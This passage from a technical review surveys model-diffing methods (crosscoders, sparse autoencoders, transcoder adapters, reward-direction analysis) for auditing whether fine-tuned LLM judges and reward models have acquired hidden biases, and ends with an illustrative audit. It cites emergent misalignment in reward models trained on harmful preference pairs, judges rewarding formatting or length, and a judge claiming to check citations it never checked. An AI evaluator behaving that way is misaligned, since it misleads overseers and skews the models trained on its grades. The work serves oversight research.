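*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) only partly fits the earlier pattern. It compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, with an ordinary dense one. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were denser than the shared ones, but those exclusive to the ordinary model were less dense. If competition were the only cause, both groups should differ from the shared latents in the same direction. However, these two models were much less alike than a judge and its predecessor, so the original pattern may still hold for judges.

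Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards shared latents altogether by having BatchTopK choose latents separately for each model. More latents then looked exclusive to one model, but more of them were halves of split pairs, and the number of genuinely exclusive latents did not rise. The bias seems to suppress false discoveries as well as real ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three crosscoder designs on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. All three learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Their own design, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model, had the shortest delay. It also recovered more of the exclusive concepts than designated shared latents did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. Its false positives were either shared concepts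 that it labelled exclusive or latents that matched no concept. An auditor could probably discard the unmatched latents because they would be hard to label, but a mislabelled shared concept would look like a real difference between the models.

They also found that, in real models, BatchTopK does not guarantee that latents that look exclusive to one model really are. They took the 500 latents per model with the most extreme relative norms from a standard BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, then transferred each latent's direction to the other model. Many of the usable directions had the same effect there, so the other model evidently had something equivalent.

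An auditor can also vary the penalty on exclusive latents. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trains 48 crosscoders, some with an extra penalty on exclusive latents and some without. The extra penalty should push information into shared latents unless an exclusive one is needed. If a suspicious latent in a judge stays exclusive with and without the extra penalty, the auditor has more reason to believe that it reflects the judge and not the crosscoder's settings.

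### Mirror features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found mirror features, which are similar exclusive latents that appear in nearly equal numbers in both models. This doesn't fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly adds features, because a judge should then have many more exclusive latents than its predecessor.

Nobody has fully explained the mirror features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected the chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training text, which could bring out chatbot-like features in both models. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed as even as before. Mirror features did not appear in their basic artificial data, where the number of exclusive latents in each model followed the true proportions. The Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues have more latents exclusive to the chat model than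 to the base model: 3,176 versus 1,437 under L1, and 134 versus 5 under BatchTopK. The exact symmetry may therefore come from Anthropic's models or training setup.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came closer to reproducing latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models have looks exclusive to one because they use it at different times. A base model might, for example, represent refusal only when an assistant refuses, while the chat model also represents it when a user asks for something harmful. In their artificial data, both models had the same concepts but did not always use them at the same time. The crosscoder represented concepts that the two models rarely used together as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

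If this explanation is right, an auditor should read the two lists of exclusive latents side by side. A latent in the judge's list that has a near-copy in the predecessor's list is probably an old concept with a new trigger, and the auditor could identify that trigger from the text on which only one of the two is active. A latent without a near-copy is more likely to be a new concept.

### Old concepts in new places

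Even a latent that passes every test may represent an old concept. Suppose the predecessor represents "confident wording" when it reads a boast, and the judge represents it both then and when it gives a grade. A crosscoder can describe the grading moments with a separate latent that has no direction in the predecessor. Latent Scaling uses only the tokens where this latent is active, and the predecessor doesn't represent the concept on those tokens, so both ratios are zero and the latent passes as new.

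Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that is now active at different times. An auditor can partly make up for this by comparing the latent's direction in the judge with all the directions in the predecessor, as they did to find their pairs. But fine-tuning can also rotate a concept's direction. If it has changed both the direction and when the concept is active, neither can be used to match the concept to the original.

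Stage-wise diffing keeps a little more information, because each latent retains its number. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies language models that have learned to process images, uses this to sort features into four groups:

- preserved, with a similar direction and similar activity
- rotated, with a different direction but a similar role
- repurposed, with a different direction and different activity
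- newly emergent

The list has no group for a feature that keeps its direction but is active on different text, such as "confident wording" in the example. The line between repurposed and new is also uncertain, because further training can reuse a little-used latent for an unrelated concept. The latent would keep its number, which would wrongly suggest that the new concept developed from the old one.

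Decoder norms may also mislead because they measure how much a latent contributes to each reconstruction, which can differ from what the latent depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) showed this in *fmxcoders*, using crosscoders that cover eight layers of one model. To measure how evenly a latent spreads over the layers, they divided the sum of its eight decoder norms by the largest one, which gives 8 for a perfectly even spread and 1 for a single layer. The average was above 7. They then set each layer's activations to zero in turn, recorded how much the latent's activation changed, and did the same division with the changes. The average was about 2, so a typical latent relied on about two layers even though its decoder norms were spread over nearly all eight.

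The evidence concerns layers, and Demou and colleagues regard the problem as distinct from the false exclusive latents that appear between two models. But a crosscoder for a judge could still have a latent with equally long directions in both models whose amount comes almost entirely from the judge's activations. The latent would look shared because its relative norm would be 0.5. This would often be harmless, since the two models' activations are nearly the same, but it could mislead an auditor on text where they differ. The auditor could test for it in the same way, by setting one model's activations to zero and checking whether the latent's amount changes.

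### Modelling the change in computation

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether crosscoder features reflect differences in how two models process information or only more superficial differences in representation. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, go directly to the processing. They keep the base model's MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) and train a small sparse network T to run beside each one, so that

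MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

where x is the block's input. T works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the change in the block's output instead of rebuilding its own input. The attention heads and everything else come from the fine-tuned model. Each latent of T therefore describes something that fine-tuning changed in a block's computation, and nobody has to infer this from decoder norms.

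In a judge, such a latent might read the old "has citations" direction and write "good answer". A crosscoder could miss this new use of a shared concept.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a larger model. They trained adapters with 8,192 latents in each of the 28 layers, on about 380 million tokens. Describing the change took far fewer active latents than describing a whole model: between 0.1 and 10 per token in each layer, where a dictionary for full activations typically has 20 to 200. The base model's top choice for the next token differed from the fine-tuned model's 39.2% of the time. Combining the fine-tuned model's attention heads with the base model's MLPs lowered this to 28.5%, and adding the adapters lowered it to between 9.2% and 13.6%. The adapters also typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that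 fine-tuning had added on reasoning benchmarks.

A language model sorted 7,000 of the latents by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% related to reasoning itself. An auditor of a judge should probably expect a similar mix, with relatively few latents that are obviously about grading.

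The researchers then studied one habit, the model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider. In one example, it correctly found that the answer to a competition problem was 70 and then wrote "Wait". They traced this word mainly to latents that promote hesitation words and latents active on the prompt's formatting. They found no meaningful influence from the proposed answer, and no latents for checking it or representing doubt. Although the habit was new, the hesitation latents mostly relied on what the base model already represented.

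They tested this by removing 5,623 latents of these two types, about 2.4% of the total. This reduced the word "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and made answers less than half as long. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. A judge's written reasoning could include similar habits. For example, a judge may write that it is checking the citations without checking them, and an adapter could help an auditor find out whether it did.

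Adapters don't settle whether a concept is new. Hu and colleagues note that the text activating a latent shows which inputs trigger new computation, but not whether the base model already represented what the latent responds to. They studied only one pair of models, and they trained the adapters to match next-token probabilities, whereas adapters for a reward model would have to match scores. The adapters also take the attention heads from the fine-tuned model, so they don't describe changes in those heads. They could therefore miss much of the change in a judge that had learned to attend to the citations just before giving its grade.

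## What changes when a language model becomes an evaluator

If the predecessor already has the concepts a judge needs, training might only have to connect them to a verdict. When training adds less, a diff can show less, and an auditor depends more on how well someone vetted the predecessor.

How much fine-tuning adds to a model probably depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example verdicts, often with the reasoning written out, while reinforcement learning usually rewards only the right verdict. The best evidence on how the two methods' effects inside the model differ comes from models trained on maths problems.

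### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares two copies of one base model trained on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's full solutions, while the other was rewarded only for a correct final answer. The paper does this for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B.

A separate crosscoder for each copy and its base can't show whether both kinds of training added the same concept, because the two dictionaries don't match. The researchers therefore also trained one crosscoder on all three models, with three directions per latent, and computed

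share of model m = ‖d_m‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_supervised‖ + ‖d_reinforced‖)

A latent with lengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 belongs mostly to the supervised copy. One with lengths of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 would be a latent that both kinds of training added.

Most latents in the pairwise crosscoders were shared with the base model. The copy trained with supervised learning had many latents strongly specific to it, and the copy trained with reinforcement learning had far fewer. The researchers also listed each copy's 50 most exclusive latents at successive points in training. Much of the supervised copy's list stayed the same from early on, while the other copy's successive lists shared almost no latents until near the end. If judges behave the same way, a judge trained on written critiques would give an auditor more exclusive latents to examine than one trained only on verdicts.

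The contrast may be exaggerated, though. The L1 penalty used in these crosscoders can make old concepts look new. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for the supervised copy, so the reinforced copy may have changed less partly because its training steps were smaller.

The reinforced copies also improved on questions outside maths, and the researchers looked for the latents responsible. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforced copy got right, they kept the latents that were much more active in the reinforced copy on all five benchmarks. This left 50 latents for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Setting the 50 latents to zero made the smaller reinforced copy fail 14–46% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. Setting them to a high value in the base model made it answer 21–38% correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that the base model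 already had the necessary knowledge.

That last result is weaker than it looks. The base model had answered all of these questions wrong, so no intervention could have lowered its score. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. The researchers report no comparison with random latents. On PIQA, a benchmark with two options per question, the same intervention got 28% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

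### What steering can recover

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a single sparse autoencoder instead of a crosscoder. They trained it on pooled activations from a model and its snapshots during reinforcement learning, so each latent has the same direction in every snapshot, and concepts that emerged during training could also get latents. In their main experiment, which used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and maths problems, only about ten of 12,288 latents changed substantially. The changes were largest near the model's output. Latents for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas became more active, while some for the objects and units in the problems became less active.

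They then steered the original model with the latents that had risen. The paper's abstract reports that this recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the detailed figures show that most of this gain was in formatting.

| | Original | Steered | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
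| In the required format, correct or not | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The differences in the middle row are within the margin of error. In the first row, steering did slightly better than reinforcement learning, so the 80% must come from some other calculation. The model mainly learned to put its answer where the grader checks for it.

Longer training did add some skill. After 2,000 more steps, the share of answers correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But Du and colleagues examined 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the earlier version solved all 29 at least once.

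They also found a group of latents that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating them in the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. So if an auditor activates a suspicious latent in a judge's predecessor and sees little effect, the latent may still be important in the judge. Du and colleagues designed an artificial test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they give no results from it, so that question remains open.

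In a judge trained by reinforcement learning, a new preference for long answers could similarly appear far down the list, below changes in how the judge lays out its verdicts.

### Inside preference models

A reward model learns in neither of these ways, since its training data are pairs of answers and its output is a number. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders to study learned preferences in 2023, with language models of at most 410 million parameters. They rewarded the models for using positive words, fitted autoencoders to each model before and after this training, and had GPT-4 describe the latents. The descriptions matched the list of rewarded words better after training, with the largest model's score rising from 59 to 81. But GPT-4's descriptions were unreliable, since in a related test it said that 13 of 50 latents in an untouched model were related to opinions about films,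 probably because all the sample text came from film reviews. Also, none of the models studied was a reward model.

A 2024 study examined a preference model, also called a reward model, with about 7 billion parameters. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer raised its score. Web addresses lowered scores so much that an irrelevant fact about Paris could score higher than an answer containing a link. The author hypothesized that preference models take most of their features from pretraining, but called this unsubstantiated and did not compare the model with its predecessor. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, and the latents didn't account for all the differences in score.

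The preference model's penalty on web addresses is a good example of what an auditor would look for. In the training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199, so the model very likely learned the penalty there. Its predecessor must already have been able to recognise a web address. Fine-tuning therefore attached a penalty to an existing concept, and a list of new concepts would not include that change.

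Later work has made reward models easier to interpret. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found interpretable features relevant to safety decisions in a reward model's activations. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of latents, so a developer can change its preferences by editing those weights. This design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter model of this type scored 73.8, about the same as several conventional reward models twice its size, though the best model scored 84.1.

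*SparseRM* builds a reward model from directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in an existing language model. If that language model stays unchanged, comparing its activations with the predecessor's would show no difference. Everything the developer added would be in the small component that turns those directions into a score, which an auditor could inspect directly.

A direct comparison is still needed. Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder trained on a reward model and its predecessor, so we can only guess how many latents would be exclusive to either model.

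### Corrupted grades

Bad training data might produce a more conspicuous change. Training a chat model on bad advice makes its toxic persona latent more active. No published study seems to have tested whether training a judge on bad grades does the same.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows that emergent misalignment can occur in evaluators. The researchers fine-tuned strong reward models on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one narrow field. In a Llama-based model, the preference for harmful answers rose from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3% across seven other fields, without much loss of general ability. The researchers also found that reward models were more vulnerable to having their preferences reversed than comparable language models. They traced the effect to two separate mechanisms at the token where the model produces its score. It is unknown whether persona latents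 play a part in either mechanism.

Wang and colleagues also produced misaligned models through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, although this took many more steps than supervised fine-tuning. The grader never changed, so the experiment is evidence about the model being graded rather than the grader.

Even harmless grades may have this effect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on false but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more broadly misaligned it became. A judge trained to accept 7 as the square root of 36 might be affected similarly if its predecessor could work out the correct answer.

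The same work gives a reason not to rely on persona features alone. Models became less misaligned when they learned a false fact as part of a coherent story than when they were told during training to assert it. Persona vectors, directions that represent character traits, did not distinguish the two kinds of training. A developer could test judges directly by fine-tuning one copy of a predecessor on correct verdicts and another on reversed ones, then using a fixed dictionary to compare the two.

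### Values that come from the base model

The evidence that evaluators inherit dispositions is much better than the evidence on what their training adds. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. They had each model score a long list of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

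The researchers sorted the words using dictionaries compiled by psychologists. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized and relative, since the Llama models also had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged five and zero.

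The reward models came from several developers, so differences in training data might have explained the split. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models that the reward models were built on. The chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the words, and so did the pretrained versions, before any chat training.

They also compared the two chat models over every token in their common vocabulary, scoring each token by

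½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is its probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever write. A word that goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 scores about 0.35, while one that goes from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing, although its probability has grown a thousandfold. "Freedom" came top of the whole vocabulary, and "Love" came last but for a formatting mark.

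This score is a simple form of model diffing, and they tested it on a planted change. They fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, and those ten words then had the ten highest scores. The test was easy, since training went over the same few words 50 times, but it shows that a diff can find an added value when the change is this blunt.

### How much training it takes to remove them

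Next, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two chat models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training on about 77,000 preference pairs, and then stopped changing.

Changing the source of the preference data had little effect on the gap between Llama and Gemma. Adding more data narrowed it, but it took around 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma one, and even the largest dataset did not remove its gap with Llama. Some reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the language model's abilities.

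These are one-word answers to questions without a right answer, and the models trained for the experiment were small. Earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but nobody has shown how much the leaning affects grades for something as long as a two-page essay. The inheritance seems well established, because it appears in finished reward models of up to 27 billion parameters, in the models they came from, and in controlled training runs.

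### What a diff cancels

The diff doesn't show an inherited bias that training leaves unchanged. If training partly corrects the bias, the diff can suggest the opposite bias. Suppose a scale measures how far a model leans towards agency, with 0 as neutral. If the predecessor is at 10 and training on human preferences brings the judge down to 6, the diff is −4, which looks like a new leaning towards communion, although the judge still leans towards agency. Something like this happened in the training runs. Between an early snapshot and the final one, the Llama reward model came to rank "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower, but it still leaned more towards agency than its Gemma counterpart.

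An auditor can partly get round this by comparing the judge with another judge that has the same training data but a different predecessor. The differences between the two must come largely from what they inherited, and the auditor could look for them internally using crosscoders for models with different architectures. But the comparison will again miss whatever both predecessors have in common, which could easily include a preference for long answers.

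So an audit of a judge can cover only what the vetting of its predecessor covered, plus whatever the diff finds. Good qualities carry over as well as bad ones. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several predecessors, and those based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at maths, graded maths answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times their size. The researchers also found that skills from a predecessor's chat training seem to carry over to the reward model. If the predecessor did well on thorough maths tests, that is some evidence that the judge can recognise a correct proof.

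Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train one language model, and found that the results were much worse when the reward model came from a different starting point than the language model, even if it did well on the benchmark. This gives developers a practical reason to build a judge from the same starting point as the model it will train. But the two will then probably share some biases, and the judge would reward the model for biases it already has.

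### Small preferences in a model that gives scores

People who vet a chat model look for things that would harm its users. A slight preference for the word "freedom" over "love" wouldn't worry them, and it probably shouldn't. The same preference matters more in a reward model, because other models are trained to produce whatever the reward model scores highest.

The standard method of training on a reward model also penalises the trained model for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the best balance between score and penalty changes the odds between two answers as follows:

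new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues set it to 0.05. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores the one about freedom 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means a 52.5% chance that people prefer it, which is barely a preference at all. But the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the trained model would choose that answer 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical optimum, but it pushes in the same direction on every prompt where the preference applies. Few people vetting a chatbot would bother to write down a preference of 52.5%.

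## From a flagged feature to a changed score

Suppose a diff shows that a latent for citations is more active in a judge than in its predecessor. The judge may reward citations, penalise them, or represent them more strongly without using them in the grade. To claim that the judge has acquired a disposition, an auditor has to show that the latent affects the score among answers of equal quality, and then that the fine-tuning caused the change.

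### The reward direction

In a reward model, the last step from activation to score is simple. The output layer multiplies each entry of the final activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

r = w·h + b

For an activation of a given length, this dot product is largest when h points the same way as w, so w is the reward direction. If a dictionary rebuilds h as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, then

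r ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + constant

Each latent's contribution to the score is therefore its activity times its alignment with the reward direction. The alignment depends only on the weights and the dictionary, so an auditor can compute it for every latent without running the judge on any text.

Suppose a new latent has activity 2 in the judge and alignment 0.05, so it adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the score. An old latent has alignment 0.8, and its activity rises from 0.5 in the predecessor to 1.5 in the judge, which adds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If two answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a lead of 0.1 into a 52.5% chance of being preferred and a lead of 0.8 into a 69% chance. The old latent changes the score much more, but a crosscoder would give it a relative decoder norm of about 0.83, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, so it would not be listed as exclusive.

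An old latent can affect the score even if fine-tuning didn't change it, because the predecessor has no output layer for scores and fine-tuning added w. For example, if "has citations" has activity 1 in both models and alignment 0.8, it adds 0.8 to the judge's score, but a comparison of activations shows no difference. An auditor should therefore compute the alignment of every latent, including the shared ones.

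A shared latent can also have different directions in the two models. Suppose w is (0, 1) and the latent's direction is (1, 0) in the predecessor and (0.6, 0.8) in the judge. Both directions have length one, so the relative norm is 0.5, but each unit of activity now adds 0.8 to the score, whereas the old direction would have added nothing. Shared latents with largely unrelated directions, like those that Lindsey and colleagues found, would therefore be worth examining in a judge.

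Since only score gaps matter, the more useful form compares two answers A and B:

r(A) − r(B) ≈ (z₁ᴬ − z₁ᴮ)(w·d₁) + (z₂ᴬ − z₂ᴮ)(w·d₂) + …

A latent for the grading template is about equally active on both answers, so it nearly cancels out, no matter how much fine-tuning raised it. This cancellation should remove many of the formatting latents that clutter a diff.

The sum is exact only at the final layer, for the vector that enters the output layer, and only if the auditor includes the dictionary's reconstruction error. Most models rescale the activation just before the output layer, so a dictionary trained before that step gives only approximate contributions. Nadaf (2026) proposes this decomposition into latents in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, but has not yet run it. The decomposition holds by construction in the reward model of Zhang and colleagues. *One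 Bias After Another* (2026) uses the same linearity to remove a bias by deleting, just before the output layer, the part of the final activation that lies along a bias direction.

A judge that writes its verdict has no w, but it has an output direction for each token. If it answers A or B, the direction for "A" minus the direction for "B" can take the place of w. If it gives a rating, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that gives a 20% chance to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5 has an expected rating of 4.1, and this average can reveal a small shift even when the printed rating stays at 4.

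A judge's verdict can also depend on the format requested. In one example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They traced such inconsistencies to late components that are separate for each format and follow a shared evaluating part in the middle-to-late layers. A late difference between a judge and its predecessor could therefore affect only how the judge expresses its verdict, so it's worth repeating any test in a second format.

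### Where the score takes shape

Most crosscoders use activations from a middle layer, which may be too early for a reward model. Nadaf tested two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, each on about 695 preference pairs. For every pair, Nadaf projected the activation at each layer onto the reward direction and noted where the gap between the two answers first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at about 90% of the model's depth, or around layer 29 of 32, for all four kinds of pair tested. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores, the average depths were between 64% and 78%, with much more variation from pair to pair.

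So at a middle layer of Skywork, a latent's alignment with w is a poor predictor of its effect on the score. But the middle layers may still contain the information that determines the score. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) copied activations from one run of a judge into another and looked for the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. Across judges that choose between two answers, the median for that layer was 58% of the way through the model, whereas projecting activations onto the output directions did not reveal the verdict until 91%. The middle layers apparently contain the decisive information in a form that later layers convert into a verdict.

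These depths are rough, since Mukherjee and Sitaram tested only ten layers per judge on a small number of pairs. When the judges rated a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at 90–100% of the model's depth. A crosscoder on a middle layer may therefore work better for a judge that compares answers than for one that rates them one at a time, and an audit of either should include a late layer.

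### Contribution and cause

A component can contribute a lot to the score without the score depending on it. Nadaf measured dependence by patching, which means running the reward model on the better answer, replacing one component's output with its output on the worse answer, and recording how much the score changes. Nadaf then ranked the 64 components (the attention and the MLP in each of 32 layers) by contribution and by patching effect. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 would mean they were identical. On one Skywork pair, the MLP in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the MLP in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

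Nadaf attributes the mismatch to other paths compensating when a late component is replaced. That can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate for it. Part of the mismatch may come from the patching itself, which copies activations position by position up to the length of the shorter answer. If the worse answer is shorter, the patch never reaches the token from which the output layer computes the score. The average gap between such answers was 6.4 points, so a change of 30 points looks more like the effect of garbled text than of a changed judgement. The correlations also rest on only three pairs per model.

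Mukherjee and Sitaram provide stronger evidence. They found a rank correlation of 0.31 between contribution and causal effect across 41 judges, and 0.32 in a smaller group of reward models. Contributions are therefore a weak guide to causes, though probably still a useful one. About 82% of the biased effect they studied reached the verdict indirectly, through other components, and a list of direct contributions omits indirect effects.

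A gradient includes them. The gradient g measures how much the score changes for a small change in each entry of an activation, taking into account everything that happens in later layers. Removing a latent with activity z and direction d should then change the score by roughly

−z(g·d)

added up over the tokens. At the vector that the output layer reads, g is simply w, so this extends the earlier formula to the rest of the model.

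Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this estimate in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using sparse autoencoders for four ordinary language models and the log-probability of the right answer in place of a score. In 91–97% of the cases where removing a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall. A linear probe, which extrapolates from how the latent and the answer vary together, was right in only 17–35%. It did worse than guessing because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's highest natural activity, the estimate was badly off for most latents.

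Nobody seems to have repeated this test on a judge's latents. Still, one backward pass gives an estimate for every latent at once, while Nadaf's patching of all 64 components took about half an hour for a single pair, so the gradient is a sensible way to choose which latents to test properly.

An auditor should be equally careful with reassuring latents. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that researchers can decode from a judge's activations, information that changes the verdict when they alter it, and information that the judge actually used. On a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Small classifiers trained on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface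 features. So a new latent for factual accuracy is not evidence in a judge's favour until someone shows that it affects the grade.

### Directions for known biases

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to connect activations with unfair scores. They took answers to 4,500 questions and changed only things that shouldn't affect the score, such as the claimed author, the tone, the citations, or a note about what other reviewers thought. They measured seven types of bias this way in seven judges that score answers from 1 to 10. On Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points on average. A note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score a little.

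In three open models, they took the answers whose scores had moved by at least two points, subtracted the activation on the original answer from the activation on the altered one, and summarised these differences as a direction for each bias. Adding this direction while the judge read an original answer lowered the score, as the cue itself would have. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the score back close to its original value.

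Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction could still just represent "low score", since Xu and colleagues chose examples whose scores had changed, so they also swapped in the direction for a different bias. It had less than half the effect of the matching one but about three to four times the effect of a random one, so the directions seem to be partly specific to each bias and partly shared.

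They then used projections onto these directions to predict when a judge would mark an altered answer down. On three benchmarks that they had not used to find the directions, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82, against about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. (AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random unfairly scored answer as riskier than a random fairly scored one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

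All seven judges were general-purpose models given a grading prompt, so the directions existed without any fine-tuning for judging. An auditor could find the directions in a predecessor and then check whether fine-tuning strengthened them, at least for biases someone has thought of.

The same seems to be true of formatting in reward models. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a dictionary trained on Llama 3.1 8B to six reward models built on that family. They found ten latents that were consistently more active on answers with Markdown formatting than on the same answers in plain text, and set them to zero. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points where the right answer had the better formatting, as expected after removing a shortcut, and by 1.0 where the formatting was equal. Sun and colleagues did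 not compare the latents' activity with the predecessor's, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning raised it. Either way, the reward models were scoring answers unfairly using concepts that the predecessor already had.

However, a single latent may be only a small part of a bias. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, with flaws such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For each kind of flaw, they averaged the change in final activation from good to flawed answers, using only pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed one. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 with w, compared with −0.05 for directions computed from all the pairs. This contrast is less informative than it looks because the score gap, w·(h_flawed − h_good), must be positive in every pair where the flawed answer wins.

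Their test on new pairs is more convincing. After they removed the directions from w, the eight reward models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted kinds of flaw. They also split each direction into a part for general style and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered that rate by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing both raised it by 16.7. An auditor who tests latents one at a time could therefore find that none matters much, even though they matter as a group.

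### A step-by-step audit

Nobody appears to have run a complete audit of this kind on a judge. The steps below combine the methods above into an illustrative audit of a reward model fine-tuned from a vetted chat model. The scores are invented.

1. Train a control judge. As in the comparison by Vetter and colleagues, the developer fine-tunes a second copy of the predecessor on good data. It gets the same prompts, format and amount of training as the audited judge, but in its verdicts long and short answers, or answers with and without citations, win equally often. Changes that appear only in the audited judge then need an explanation other than learning to grade. This may just be chance, so a second control trained with a different random seed would help. An outside auditor could build a control from public preference data, but it would differ from the judge in more ways.

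2. Collect grading transcripts, with the judge's exact template, to replace the general text that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. The output layer reads the score from a single token, so if transcripts average 500 tokens, 100 million tokens contain only 200,000 of these. The auditor should sample them more heavily. This step establishes nothing about the judge, but without it the crosscoder may never learn a latent that is active only when the judge decides on a grade.

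3. Train crosscoders on the predecessor, the judge and the control together, at a middle layer, at about 90% of depth, and on the vector that the output layer reads. A fixed dictionary from the predecessor may not be good enough for the late layers. Sun and colleagues found that theirs rebuilt the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 and much worse after that. The result is a list of representations that differ between the judge and both of the other models, with the layers where they differ.

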